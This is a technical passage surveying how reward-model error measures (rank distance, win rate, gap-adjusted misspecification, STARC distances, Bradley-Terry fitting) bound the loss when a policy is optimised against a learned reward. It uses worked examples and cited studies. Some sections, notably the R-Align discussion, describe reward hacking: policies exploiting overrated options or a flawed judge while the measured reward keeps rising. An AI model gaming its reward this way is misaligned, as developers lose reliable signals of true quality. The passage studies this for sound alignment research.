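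The guarantee fails when the choice is between lotteries. Suppose A, B and C are truly worth 1, 0.01 and 0, and a model scores them 1, 0.99 and 0, so their order is correct. The choice is between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability 98% and C otherwise. The lottery's expected score under the model is 0.98, which is below B's 0.99, so the model selects B. This loses 0.97, because the lottery is truly worth 0.98 and B is worth 0.01.

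This matters in practice because a randomised policy is a lottery over options. With a penalty for moving away from the original language model, the best policy usually spreads its probability over many answers, and the right spread depends on how much better some answers are than others. The sizes of these differences also matter when a developer chooses between two policies that are each better on different questions.

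### Pairwise error and squared error can disagree completely

Sriraman and Block show that a small rank distance does not imply a small squared error, or vice versa. For example, suppose the model's score is c times the true value V, with c positive. The model then orders the options correctly, so the rank distance is zero, but the expected squared error is (c − 1)² times the average of V², which can be as large as we like.

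For the other direction, they construct many options of almost equal value. With probability p, the sampling distribution draws an excellent option worth R. Otherwise, it draws an option whose value is uniform between 0 and ε/2. The model's score is the true value plus an error that is ε or −ε with equal probability, independently for each draw. The expected squared error is exactly ε², which can be tiny. But when neither draw is the excellent option, the two errors have opposite signs half of the time, and the 2ε gap between them is larger than the true difference. The model then orders the pair correctly only half of the time, so the rank distance is at least (1 − p)²/4. If p is 0.1, the model gets at least 20% of pairs wrong, however small ε is.

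In the second construction, the two options in each misordered pair differ in value by at most ε/2, so choosing the wrong one loses very little value. A large rank distance can therefore be a false alarm. The failure in the 10-by-10 example is more dangerous because the rank distance is small but the loss is large.

### A bound on win rate

A small rank distance does limit one kind of loss. The *win rate* of a policy π is the probability that an option drawn from π beats one drawn from the sampling distribution, with ties counting as one half. A policy that copies the sampling distribution has a win rate of 50%.

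The win rate is the average of φ_V(x, y), with x drawn from π and y from μ. Judging the policy by the model instead of V replaces φ_V with φ_f. By the change of measure from the previous section, the win rate changes by at most

Σ μ(x) μ(y) · [π(x)/μ(x)] · |φ_V(x, y) − φ_f(x, y)|

which is no more than the largest density ratio times δ. For best-of-N, no density ratio exceeds N, so the model's estimate of the win rate is wrong by at most Nδ. In the 10-by-10 example, with the squared-error fit as the model, the figures are as follows.

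| N | Win rate according to the model | True win rate | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 5 | 73% | 71% | 6% |
| 15 | 89% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | 96% | 59% | none |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 41% | none |

The true win rate peaks at N = 15, as the mean value did, and eventually falls below the 50% of a random draw.

Sriraman and Block build a full guarantee on this step. Let π* be any policy that the developer would like to match, and let E_M(π*) be the average under μ of the amount by which π*'s density ratio exceeds M. It is zero if the ratio never exceeds M. Up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-N falls short of that of π* by at most

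N δ log(1/δ) + E_K(π*), where K = N/log(1/δ).

The proof replaces π* with the closest policy whose density ratio never exceeds K, which lowers the win rate by E_K(π*). Rejection sampling can imitate this capped policy, and with N draws it almost always succeeds. Best-of-N scores at least as high under the model because it takes the highest-scoring of the same draws. Switching between the model's scores and V's adds errors of at most Kδ for the capped policy and Nδ for best-of-N.

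They also prove a lower bound that matches this guarantee except for the logarithm. It applies to every algorithm that can sample responses and look up their scores, provided no single response has positive probability under the sampling distribution. For each such algorithm, there is a problem with rank distance at most δ where the shortfall is at least a constant times the smallest value of Mδ + E_M(π*) over all M.

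In the hard problem behind this bound, the model scores every response equally, but a hidden 1% of responses are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Nearly all pairs are true ties, so even this uninformative model has a rank distance just under 1%. The responses whose probability an algorithm more than doubles can make up at most half of the base probability. The good responses can therefore be among the rest, where the algorithm finds them at most 2% of the time. A comparator that finds them half of the time has a win rate 24 percentage points higher.

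Sampling from the top 1/M of responses has a similar guarantee, with a harmful term of Mδ that does not change as N grows. The chi-squared penalty, which came close to the best possible guarantee for mean value, can do worse than this method on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor. So the choice of objective can change which algorithm is better.

### No bound on expected value

The same small rank distance does not limit the loss of expected value if values have no upper limit. Suppose the model gives its highest score to a tenth of all responses and 0 to the rest. Of the top-scoring responses, 10% are worthless and the others are worth c. The scores don't distinguish them, so for any algorithm there is a version of the problem where at least 10% of its picks from this group are worthless. It then loses at least c/10 on average compared with a policy that always picks a valuable response.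 The rank distance is just under 1% for every c, so increasing c can make the loss arbitrarily large. Sriraman and Block prove that such a problem exists for every algorithm, even as the rank distance tends to zero.

Limiting the range of V makes the loss finite, but the loss can still be almost as large as the range. For example, one of 1,000 equally likely options might be worth 1 and the others all worth different amounts below 0.01. A model that swaps the best two and orders the rest correctly misorders one pair in 499,500. Its top choice has a win rate of 99.85%, compared with 99.95% for the best option, but is worth over 0.99 less.

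### Is win rate the right objective?

One argument for win rate is that it needs only comparisons, which developers can observe. Sriraman and Block argue that if people only ever compare answers, nobody sees a true numerical reward, and it is unclear whether one exists beyond the order. Evaluators of open-ended answers usually report win rates against a reference model, and developers train reward models on comparisons. Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores. *Preference learning made easy* proves that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both the preferences in the comparison data and how often each option occurs there.

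However, with a known link function, win frequencies also carry information about the size of preference differences. Using only the order means choosing to discard this information, which is imperfect because it depends on the link being correct and on people being inconsistent in the way the link assumes.

Win rate also has its own numerical scale. A lemma in Sriraman and Block's proof shows that a policy's win rate against the sampling distribution is the average percentile of the options it picks (with ties placed at the middle of their range). Maximising win rate therefore means maximising the expected percentile of V rather than the expected value of V itself. On the percentile scale, moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile counts as much as moving from the 89th to the 99th, and moving above the 99th can add at most one point.

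That scale is reasonable for some uses, such as choosing between styles of prose, but poor when rare outcomes matter most. If a medical chatbot replaces one answer in 100 with lethal advice, its win rate falls by at most one percentage point, the same as if those answers were only the dullest available. Sriraman and Block acknowledge in their proofs that the problems that make best-of-N suboptimal for expected reward rely on rare responses with very high rewards, which hardly affect win rate. Their theorem is therefore a good reason to use best-of-N when only typical quality matters, but it doesn't remove the danger identified in the squared-error results.

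### Distances that weight the top of the ranking

A system that optimises a model uses the top of its ranking, so an obvious improvement is to give more weight to pairs near the top:

Σ w(x, y) |φ_V(x, y) − φ_f(x, y)| / Σ w(x, y)

The difficulty is deciding which ranking defines the top. In the 10-by-10 example, the squared-error fit reverses only 1.1% of the pairs that include one of the 18 truly best options, but 59% of the pairs that include the option the model ranks first. That option is near the top only in the model's ranking, so weights based on V's ranking alone would miss it.

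Another approach is to draw k options and record whether the model's favourite is truly one of the best in the group. For k = 2 this is the usual accuracy test, apart from the treatment of ties. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses k = 4 in most of its benchmark for reward models. Each question has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the model passes only if the correct one scores highest. Random guessing passes 25% of the time, instead of 50% with pairs, and reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the earlier RewardBench.

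The squared-error fit in the 10-by-10 example shows how much k matters.

| Options in the group | Probability that the model's favourite is not a best option |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 1.8% |
| 15 | 13% |
| 100 | 63% |

If k equals the N that a developer will use for best-of-N, this test measures the probability of choosing something other than the best draw. In the example, V takes only two values, so multiplying that probability by 0.5 gives the average loss relative to the best draw. In general, the test measures how often mistakes happen but not how large they are.

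RewardBench 2 uses the size of score differences in one of its six categories. The questions in that category have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and part of the result depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. A transformation that preserves order can therefore change this result, although it leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

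### Accuracy predicts best-of-N better than training

Developers use accuracy because it takes little compute to measure, and they hope it predicts how good a policy will be after it is optimised against the reward model. For best-of-N, the evidence is fairly good. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models, using each to choose among 16 responses from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, factual questions, instruction-following and open-ended chat. Average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated with average results on the tasks at 0.87. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely than it would be among a few strong candidates.

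Malik and colleagues then trained the same language model by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very inaccurate reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of roughly the same quality, close to the 60.3 of a model trained by DPO on the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had been built on a different base model from the policy or trained on different prompts. They conclude that developers should apply the recipe for a successful reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model.

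The choice of pairs in the benchmark also makes a large difference. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' quality, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise claims that its benchmark predicts the results of both best-of-N and reinforcement learning better than other benchmarks do. Both papers test their own benchmarks, but their results fit the point that a rank distance is only meaningful together with a sampling distribution.

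*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often trained language models give a higher likelihood to the preferred of two answers. Most models did so less than 60% of the time on common datasets. This accuracy correlated strongly with win rate when the model was close to the reference model used in training.

### Why the spacing of scores matters for training

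The contrast between best-of-N and reinforcement learning has a theoretical explanation. Best-of-N chooses among definite responses, so only order matters. Policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, adjust a whole distribution step by step. In the simplest case, where each response has its own adjustable parameter, the push on a response is

π(x) × (f(x) − average score under π)

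If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, training changes their probabilities slowly, even if the scores rank them correctly. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores with *reward variance*, the variance of the reward model's scores over responses from the current policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least on the order of the initial reward variance to the power −1/3.

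For any starting policy, there is therefore a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that misorders nearly every pair but makes training fast. The accurate model slows training by giving likely responses nearly equal scores, while the inaccurate one speeds it up by scoring a single good response far above everything else. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

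To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, on simulated preferences, using another reward model as V. They built five reward models that differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own responses. A sixth kept V's order exactly but had smaller gaps between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

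| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| V itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83. Its correlation was −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised V faster than training on V itself.

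The negative correlations need caution because they come from only six reward models, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy is not always negatively related to the gain. They also found that an imperfect model's advantage is temporary, since with longer training the true reward it produces levels off sooner and can fall. More accurate models generally reached a given true reward while staying closer to the original policy. So variance mainly affects how fast a policy improves, while accuracy has more to do with whether it improves in the right direction.

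The best reward model also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, no single reward model was best for all of them. Training with the highest-variance reward model increased that model's scores the most, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

### Harmless errors, helpful errors and correct verdicts for bad reasons

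Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, use a similar analysis to separate errors by their effect on training. Giving a bad response the wrong low score usually does no harm, because a response that scores below the policy's average doesn't attract probability. Errors on very unlikely responses also have little effect at first, but the probability below which an error is negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training. This result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier examples, where a long or unrestricted search finds a rare, overrated option.

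Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer worth 0 with probability 60%, a mediocre one worth 0.6 with probability 39%, and an excellent one worth 1 with probability 1%. The average is 0.244. If the reward model equals V, the initial push on the mediocre answer is 0.39 × 0.356, about 18 times the push of 0.01 × 0.756 on the excellent one. The policy shifts toward the mediocre answer, and training can stall there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a 0 pushes up only the excellent one, so it can train the policy better than V does. Yet its rank distance from V is 23%, because it ties every mediocre answer with every bad one.

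Shang and colleagues also designed versions of accuracy that weight each misordered pair by its expected harm to training. In experiments with the Llama, OLMo and Qwen model families, these weighted versions usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was still sometimes weak.

Two reward models can also agree on the test pairs for very different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two language models that write a justification before choosing between answers. Their accuracies on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. But when each was used as the reward model to train the same policy, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising.

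Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the justifications. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasoning that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might prefer a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. That judge is right on any test pair where the better reply has bullet points, but a policy trained against it can learn to add them without the sympathy. The evidence is limited because the comparison involves only two reward models, and a third language model, Gemini-3-Pro, both prepared the reference explanations and judged the matches. Still, it plausibly explains how a rank distance can stay almost the same while the risk from optimisation changes a great deal.

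## Distances that weight errors by their effect on the decision

In the example of 100 flats, one uninhabitable flat determined the sup-norm distance, although nobody choosing from all 100 would take it. The same error on the best flat could change the decision. So it makes sense to allow larger errors where they do less harm. Top-weighted rank distances do this crudely, and research on bandits and reward learning has produced more precise versions.

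### Gap-adjusted misspecification

Let V* be the value of the best option. The *gap* of an option x is V* − V(x), the decision loss from choosing it. Liu and colleagues call f a gap-adjusted approximation of V if, for some ρ below 1,

|V(x) − f(x)| ≤ ρ (V* − V(x)) for every option x.

If ρ is 0.5, the model's score for an option 10 worse than the best can be off by up to 5, but its score for the best option must be exactly right. The structural distance is the smallest ρ that any member of the model class achieves. A weaker version of the definition first allows a constant shift in all the scores.

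Choosing the option that such a model scores highest loses no value. The best option scores exactly V*, and any worse option x scores at most V(x) + ρ(V* − V(x)), which is below V* because ρ is below 1. The best option therefore still has the highest score, however large the errors are on other options. If an imperfect optimiser stops at an option whose score is η below the highest, the loss is at most η/(1 − ρ).

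In the example of the flats, the function a + b is wrong by 40 about the uninhabitable flat and right about all the others. That flat is 58 worse than the best one, so ρ is 40/58, or 0.69. Subtracting about 4.7 for each attribute at its bottom level reduces ρ to 0.53. No additive function does better, because the errors at the four corners of the rectangle from (1, 1) to (10, 10) must add up to at least 40 and the gaps add up to 76, so ρ is at least 40/76, or 0.53. The sup-norm bound allowed a loss of 20 here, but the gap-adjusted condition correctly guarantees a loss of zero.

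### Why the permanent loss disappears

In a linear bandit, the learner fits a linear model to the values observed so far. Let r be the loss in one round, and let s be the amount by which the chosen option's score under the best approximating model falls short of the highest score. If every error is at most ε, which Liu and colleagues call uniform misspecification, then

r ≤ s + 2ε.

Learning can bring s towards zero, but the 2ε remains in every round. This is consistent with the earlier lower bound proportional to εT, where T is the number of rounds.

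With gap-adjusted errors, the model is exactly right about the best option, and its error on the chosen option is at most ρr. This gives r ≤ s + ρr, and therefore

r ≤ s/(1 − ρ).

The loss now goes to zero as s does. Liu and colleagues call this a self-bounding argument because the loss limits the error that contributes to it.

A learner also has to estimate the weights from observations that include the model's errors, which requires a ρ far below 1. Liu and colleagues analysed LinUCB, a standard algorithm that scores each option by the highest value consistent with the data so far. They proved that its total loss over T rounds grows only like √T, ignoring logarithms, if ρ is below roughly 1/(8d√(log T)), where d is the number of features. They point out that 1/√(log T) is still 0.19 when T is a trillion. An additive model on a 10-by-10 grid has 19 free parameters, which makes 1/(8d) about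 0.007 and the limit on ρ at that T about 0.001.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, removed the dependence on T with an algorithm that works in phases. In each phase, it samples the remaining options, refits the weights and discards the options that score clearly below the top. It then doubles the sample size. The surviving options have smaller gaps, and therefore smaller errors, so the data become more reliable as the learner needs more precision. The algorithm tolerates ρ up to 1/(16√d), which is 0.014 for 19 parameters. The 2023 paper had conjectured that some algorithm could handle any ρ below 1, but *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that no algorithm can tolerate ρ of a higher order than 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

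### The 10-by-10 example is exactly at the limit

In the 10-by-10 example, the 18 single-top options have a gap of zero, so f must give each of them exactly 0.5. By additivity, the scores of (10, 10) and (1, 1) must then add up to 1. Both options are worth 0, so at least one of them has an error of 0.5 or more. That option has a gap of 0.5, so ρ must be at least 1, which is where the guarantee stops. The only additive function that achieves ρ = 1 gives every option a score of 0.5, so a system that optimises it could choose any option, including one that loses 0.5.

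We can loosen the condition by allowing an extra error of ε on every option, including the best:

|V(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε + ρ (V* − V(x)).

The three-step proof for the sup-norm then gives a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). This equals the old bound of 2ε when ρ is zero, and it is zero when ε is zero. But the new bound doesn't help in the 10-by-10 example. The errors around the rectangle must add up to at least 1, and the loosened condition allows a total of at most 4ε + ρ. So ε must be at least (1 − ρ)/4, which makes the bound at least 0.5 for every choice of ρ.

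The gap-adjusted condition can also fail when the model leads to a perfect decision. The function that gives 0.5 to one top level and −0.1 to the other loses nothing on the full menu, but it is wrong about nine of the best options. Because their gap is zero, no ρ is large enough to satisfy the condition. The condition requires the model to be right about every best option, although ranking one of them first is enough.

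### Good choices from very wrong models

*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2026) identifies problems where least squares ranks the best option first under every sampling distribution, and calls these problems robust. It doesn't limit the size of the errors.

Their 2023 preprint illustrates this with two options and a model that has one feature and no intercept. The feature is 3 for the first option and 1 for the second, so a model with weight θ scores them 3θ and θ. Suppose the options are truly worth 20 and 18. Fitting the model to data on the first option alone gives θ = 20/3, or about 6.7, and fitting it to data on the second alone gives θ = 18. Any mixture of the two gives a weighted average of these values, so θ is always positive and the first option always scores higher.

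The table compares this case with another from the preprint, where the values are 20 and 3, and with a third case where the second option is worth −3.

| True values | Sup-norm distance | Gap | Possible θ | Always picks the better option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 3 | 2.75 | 17 | 3 to 6.7 | Yes |
| 20 and 18 | 8.5 | 2 | 6.7 to 18 | Yes |
| 20 and −3 | 7.25 | 23 | −3 to 6.7 | No |

When the second option is worth −3 and makes up more than 20/21 of the data, θ is negative and the model prefers that option, which loses 23. Yet the sup-norm distance is smaller here than in the case of 20 and 18, where the model never makes a mistake. The gap-adjusted condition also misses that success. Matching the 20 exactly requires θ = 6.7, which is 11.3 too low for the second option, whose gap is only 2. (The example depends on leaving out the intercept, since a model with one could fit any two values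 exactly.)

For a linear model with d features, Banerjee and Gopalan prove that an analyst only needs to check the exact fits to show that every weighted least-squares fit ranks the best option first. An exact fit is the set of weights that matches the true values of d options, chosen so that those values determine the weights. Every weighted least-squares fit is an average of exact fits, so if all the exact fits rank the best option first, all the weighted fits do too. As long as the problem isn't on the edge of the robust region, total loss grows only like √T for both LinUCB and ε-greedy, a simpler algorithm that picks the top-scoring option except for occasional random exploration.

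A small ρ does not make a problem robust in this sense. The flats have a ρ of 0.53, but suppose the data include only two flats in the worst location: the uninhabitable one at (1, 1), worth −38, and the one at (2, 1), worth 3. Suppose also that the data include no other flat of size 2. Least squares then attributes the whole difference of 41 to size and gives the flat at (2, 10) a score of 52. The best flat, at (10, 10), scores only 20, so the buyer takes the one at (2, 10) and loses 8. The 10-by-10 example isn't robust either, since even with equal sampling the least-squares fit puts the double-top option first.

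### STARC distances in three steps

Many systems make a sequence of choices. A robot, for example, moves from one state to another, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The value of a policy, J(π), is its expected total reward, with each later step discounted by a further factor of γ. Reward functions that look very different can rank all policies identically, so Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (standardised reward comparison) distances to ignore differences that don't affect the ranking. The calculation has three steps.

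1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward function with a standard representative of all those that differ from it only by *potential shaping* or *redistribution*. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward, where Φ is any function of the state. These terms cancel along a path, so the expected total changes by the same amount for every policy. Redistribution shifts reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward.
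2. Normalise. Divide the result by its size in some norm, so that positive multiples of a reward function become identical.
3. Compare. Measure the distance between the two standardised functions.

One way to canonicalise a reward is to replace it with the expected gain from taking the action now and following a fixed reference policy afterwards, compared with following that policy from the start. Skalse and Abate instead use the representative with the smallest Euclidean norm.

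For a single choice from a finite menu, canonicalising can mean subtracting the average value. With Euclidean norms in the other two steps, the distance depends only on the correlation between the two value functions. Skalse and Abate halve this distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. In the 10-by-10 example, V and its least-squares fit have a correlation of 0.88 and a halved distance of 0.24.

A STARC distance of zero means that two reward functions rank all policies identically. For a single choice, the policies include all lotteries, so the earlier model that ordered A, B and C correctly but misjudged a lottery has a positive STARC distance, even though its rank distance is zero.

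### Bounds on regret in both directions

Suppose someone replaces a policy with another that the learned reward function rates at least as highly. The *worst-case regret*, W, is the most true value such a replacement can lose, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies' true values. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d *sound* if W ≤ U·d for some constant U, and *complete* if W ≥ L·d for some positive constant L. The same constants must hold for every pair of reward functions in the given environment. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees low regret, and completeness means that when the distance is large, some replacement would lose a lot of true value.

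Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties are equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant times the other. If d is complete with constant L and d′ is sound with constant U′, then d ≤ W/L ≤ (U′/L)·d′. Swapping the two distances gives the bound in the other direction.

Worst-case regret covers replacements that an optimiser might never make. In the 10-by-10 example, the additive function that loses nothing on the full menu is 0.50 from V, about twice as far as the least-squares fit, which loses the whole range. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

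### The norm still matters

STARC distances allow many choices of norm. The normalising step can use any norm on the canonicalised functions, including the difference between the best and worst policies' values. The comparing step can use any *admissible* metric, meaning one that lies between two positive constant multiples of some norm. The sup-norm, the Euclidean norm, the sum of absolute errors and the angle between the standardised functions all qualify. Rank distance does not, because an arbitrarily small change in values can reverse the order of a pair.

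With finitely many states and actions, a reward function is a finite list of numbers, and all norms on such lists are equivalent. For n equally likely options,

RMS error ≤ largest error ≤ √n × RMS error.

The second inequality holds because the sum of the squared errors is at least the square of the largest one. In the least-squares fit to the 10-by-10 example, the largest error is 9 times the RMS error, close to the limit of √n = 10. On a 100-by-100 grid, the ratio is 99 and the limit is 100.

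The constants in the regret bounds can grow with the number of options too. On the 10-by-10 grid, the least-squares fit has a worst-case regret of 1, the whole range, at a Euclidean STARC distance of 0.24, so U must be at least 4.1. On the 100-by-100 grid, the regret is still 1 but the distance is only 0.07, so U must be at least 14. Without knowing the constant, a developer can't tell whether a distance of 0.07 is safe.

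Other norms avoid this growth. If we normalise by the difference between the best and worst policies' values and then compare with the sup-norm, the lemmas of Skalse and colleagues give U = 2/(1 − γ), however many states there are. For a single choice, U is 2, the same factor as in the ordinary sup-norm bound. The choice of norm therefore still matters despite the equivalence theorem, because two equivalent distances can give very different guarantees on large problems.

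### Experiments with STARC distances

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances on randomly generated problems with 32 states and 4 actions. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions, they measured how well each distance correlated with the regret from optimising the wrong reward function. Their baselines included EPIC and DARD, two earlier distances that adjust for potential shaping but not for redistribution.

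| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with Euclidean norms | 0.856 |
| STARC with sums of absolute values | 0.873 |

STARC's canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms tested. But the norms could matter more than the canonicalisation. Replacing EPIC's Euclidean norms with versions of the sup-norm cut its correlation with regret from 0.778 to 0.052. A norm that gives a good worst-case guarantee can predict typical regret poorly, at least on random problems and with EPIC's canonicalisation.

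They also estimated distances by sampling in Reacher, a simulation of a robot arm that reaches for a target. On a scale from 0 to 2, a reward function with an added second target was 1.26 from the original, a random one was 1.38 and the negative of the original was 1.71, which is the expected order. However, a version that differed only by potential shaping had an estimated distance of 0.90, although its true distance is zero.

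Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise inflated the estimates, because errors of either sign add to the measured distance. That can't fully explain the errors, because the estimate for the negative was below its true distance of 2. Noise may have biased all the estimates towards 1.41, the distance between two uncorrelated reward functions. Either way, the estimates were good enough to rank the reward functions but not to use in a regret bound.

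### Dependence on the optimum, the menu and the environment

An analyst needs to know V* to calculate the gaps, but anyone who knew which options had a gap of zero could choose one of them without a model. The bandit algorithms avoid this circularity because they never use the gaps, and the gap-adjusted condition appears only in the proofs. The condition helps explain why a wrong model can work well, but an analyst can't easily report ρ for a new problem.

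An analyst who doesn't know V* exactly, but knows it is at most M, can use M − V(x) in place of the gap. This is the same as the loosened condition with ε = ρ(M − V*), so the loss is at most 2ρ(M − V*)/(1 − ρ). For example, if no flat can be worth more than 21, the function a + b has ρ = 40/59, and the loss is at most 4.2. The analyst still has to know how bad the other options are, because an error of 40 is acceptable only on a very bad flat.

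The gaps also change with the menu. In the earlier case where the buyer can only take the uninhabitable flat or stay put, the flat's gap shrinks from 58 to 38. The error of a + b on that flat is still 40, so ρ rises from 0.69 to 1.05 and the guarantee no longer applies.

STARC distances depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which determine what counts as redistribution. If an action can never lead to some state, the reward for arriving there by that action has no effect on the distance. Two reward functions can therefore be at distance zero where a robot trains, if a door there is always locked, and far apart where it later works, if the door is open. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a serious limitation, because developers can measure the distance in the environment where they will use the system, and they only need to sample from it to do so. Developers still need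 access to that environment in advance. EPIC doesn't depend on transition probabilities, but it is neither sound nor complete.

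## From the nearest model to the model that is learned

A learning procedure may return a model much worse than the nearest one. In the 10-by-10 example, the additive function nearest in the sup-norm has a largest error of 0.25, while the least-squares fit has a largest error of 0.81.

If the sampling distribution draws the two attributes independently, the largest error of the least-squares fit is at most four times the sup-norm distance. Let g be the nearest function in the sup-norm, with largest error e, and let h = V − g. Least squares applied to V gives g plus the least-squares fit to h, which is a row mean plus a column mean minus the overall mean. Each mean lies between −e and e, so the fit to h is at most 3e in size and misses h by at most 4e. The fit to V misses V by the same amount. In the example the limit is 1, and the actual error is 0.81 and approaches the limit as the grid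 grows. With n independent attributes, the factor is 2n instead of 4.

Badly chosen data can remove this protection. Suppose a model has one feature and an intercept, and the data contain only options where the feature is 0 or 0.1. If V is e below the best line at 0 and e above it at 0.1, the fitted line is too steep, and it is 19e above the best line when the feature is 1. If V is again e below the best line there, the fitted model is wrong by 20e.

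### Likelihood fitting is a projection

Developers usually fit Bradley–Terry models by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. With unlimited data, this is also a projection, as Pukdee and colleagues prove. If people prefer x to y with probability p and the model predicts q, the misfit on that pair is the KL divergence

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

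The training loss is a constant plus a multiple of the average misfit, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data, so pairs that nobody compares have no influence. If the preferences have the Bradley–Terry form, the misfit can be zero on every pair, and the weights don't affect the answer. Otherwise, no scores fit every pair, and the weights determine which pairs the model gets right.

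Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic preferences. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores could fit them exactly, but kept the best-fitting scores the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the RMS difference between the learned scores and the best-fitting scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because even the best-fitting scores mispredict the altered preferences. On the original preferences, that error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

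The way developers assemble pairs can guarantee the Bradley–Terry form. Suppose they take the "preferred" answers from one generator and the "rejected" answers from another, drawing the two independently for each prompt. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the resulting data always fit a Bradley–Terry model, in which an answer's score is the log of the ratio of its probability under the first generator to its probability under the second. The structural distance is then zero, but the scores reflect human values only as far as the choice of generators does. If developers instead create each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent and the Bradley–Terry form may not hold.

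### When the fit reverses a preference

Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. A is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. If the data cover all three pairs equally, the best-fitting scores are 0.69 for B, 0 for A and −0.78 for C, so the model ranks B first.

| Pair | True preference | Fitted preference |
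|---|---|---|
| A over B | 51% | 33% |
| A over C | 51% | 69% |
| B over C | 99% | 81% |

The fit makes this mistake because maximum likelihood matches win totals. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, since otherwise a small change in its score would reduce the loss. In 200 comparisons per option, B wins 148 and A wins 102. When all options face the same opponents equally often, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the order of the scores has to follow the order of the totals. (Counting a comparison with itself as half a win gives every option the same opponents.)

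The fit ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule equivalent to ranking them by average win rate. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) credit this general result to Siththaranjan and colleagues in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Changing how often people compare each pair can change the winner. In the example, A comes first only if people compare B with C less than about 2% as often as each of the other pairs.

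B has the highest win rate against a random opponent, so ranking it first is right for a developer who wants to maximise win rate, but a mistake for one who wants an option that no majority would vote to replace.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, identify a common case where the fit does rank a Condorcet winner first. Each pair must have a single verdict, either because only one person judged it or because the developer replaced several judgements with the majority's choice. A Condorcet winner in such data wins every comparison, so the likelihood keeps improving as its score rises above the others. Majority verdicts would give A two wins in the example, B one and C none, and the fit would put A first. (The best score for A is then infinite, so in practice it depends on a cap, a penalty or when training stops.)

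This result applies to the recorded verdicts, which may differ from the population's majority preferences. If one randomly chosen person judges each pair in the example, A wins both of its comparisons only 26% of the time. A reward model also tends to give similar answers similar scores, which works much like pooling the verdicts on many similar pairs. The fit may then depend on average win rates again, even though each pair has only one label.

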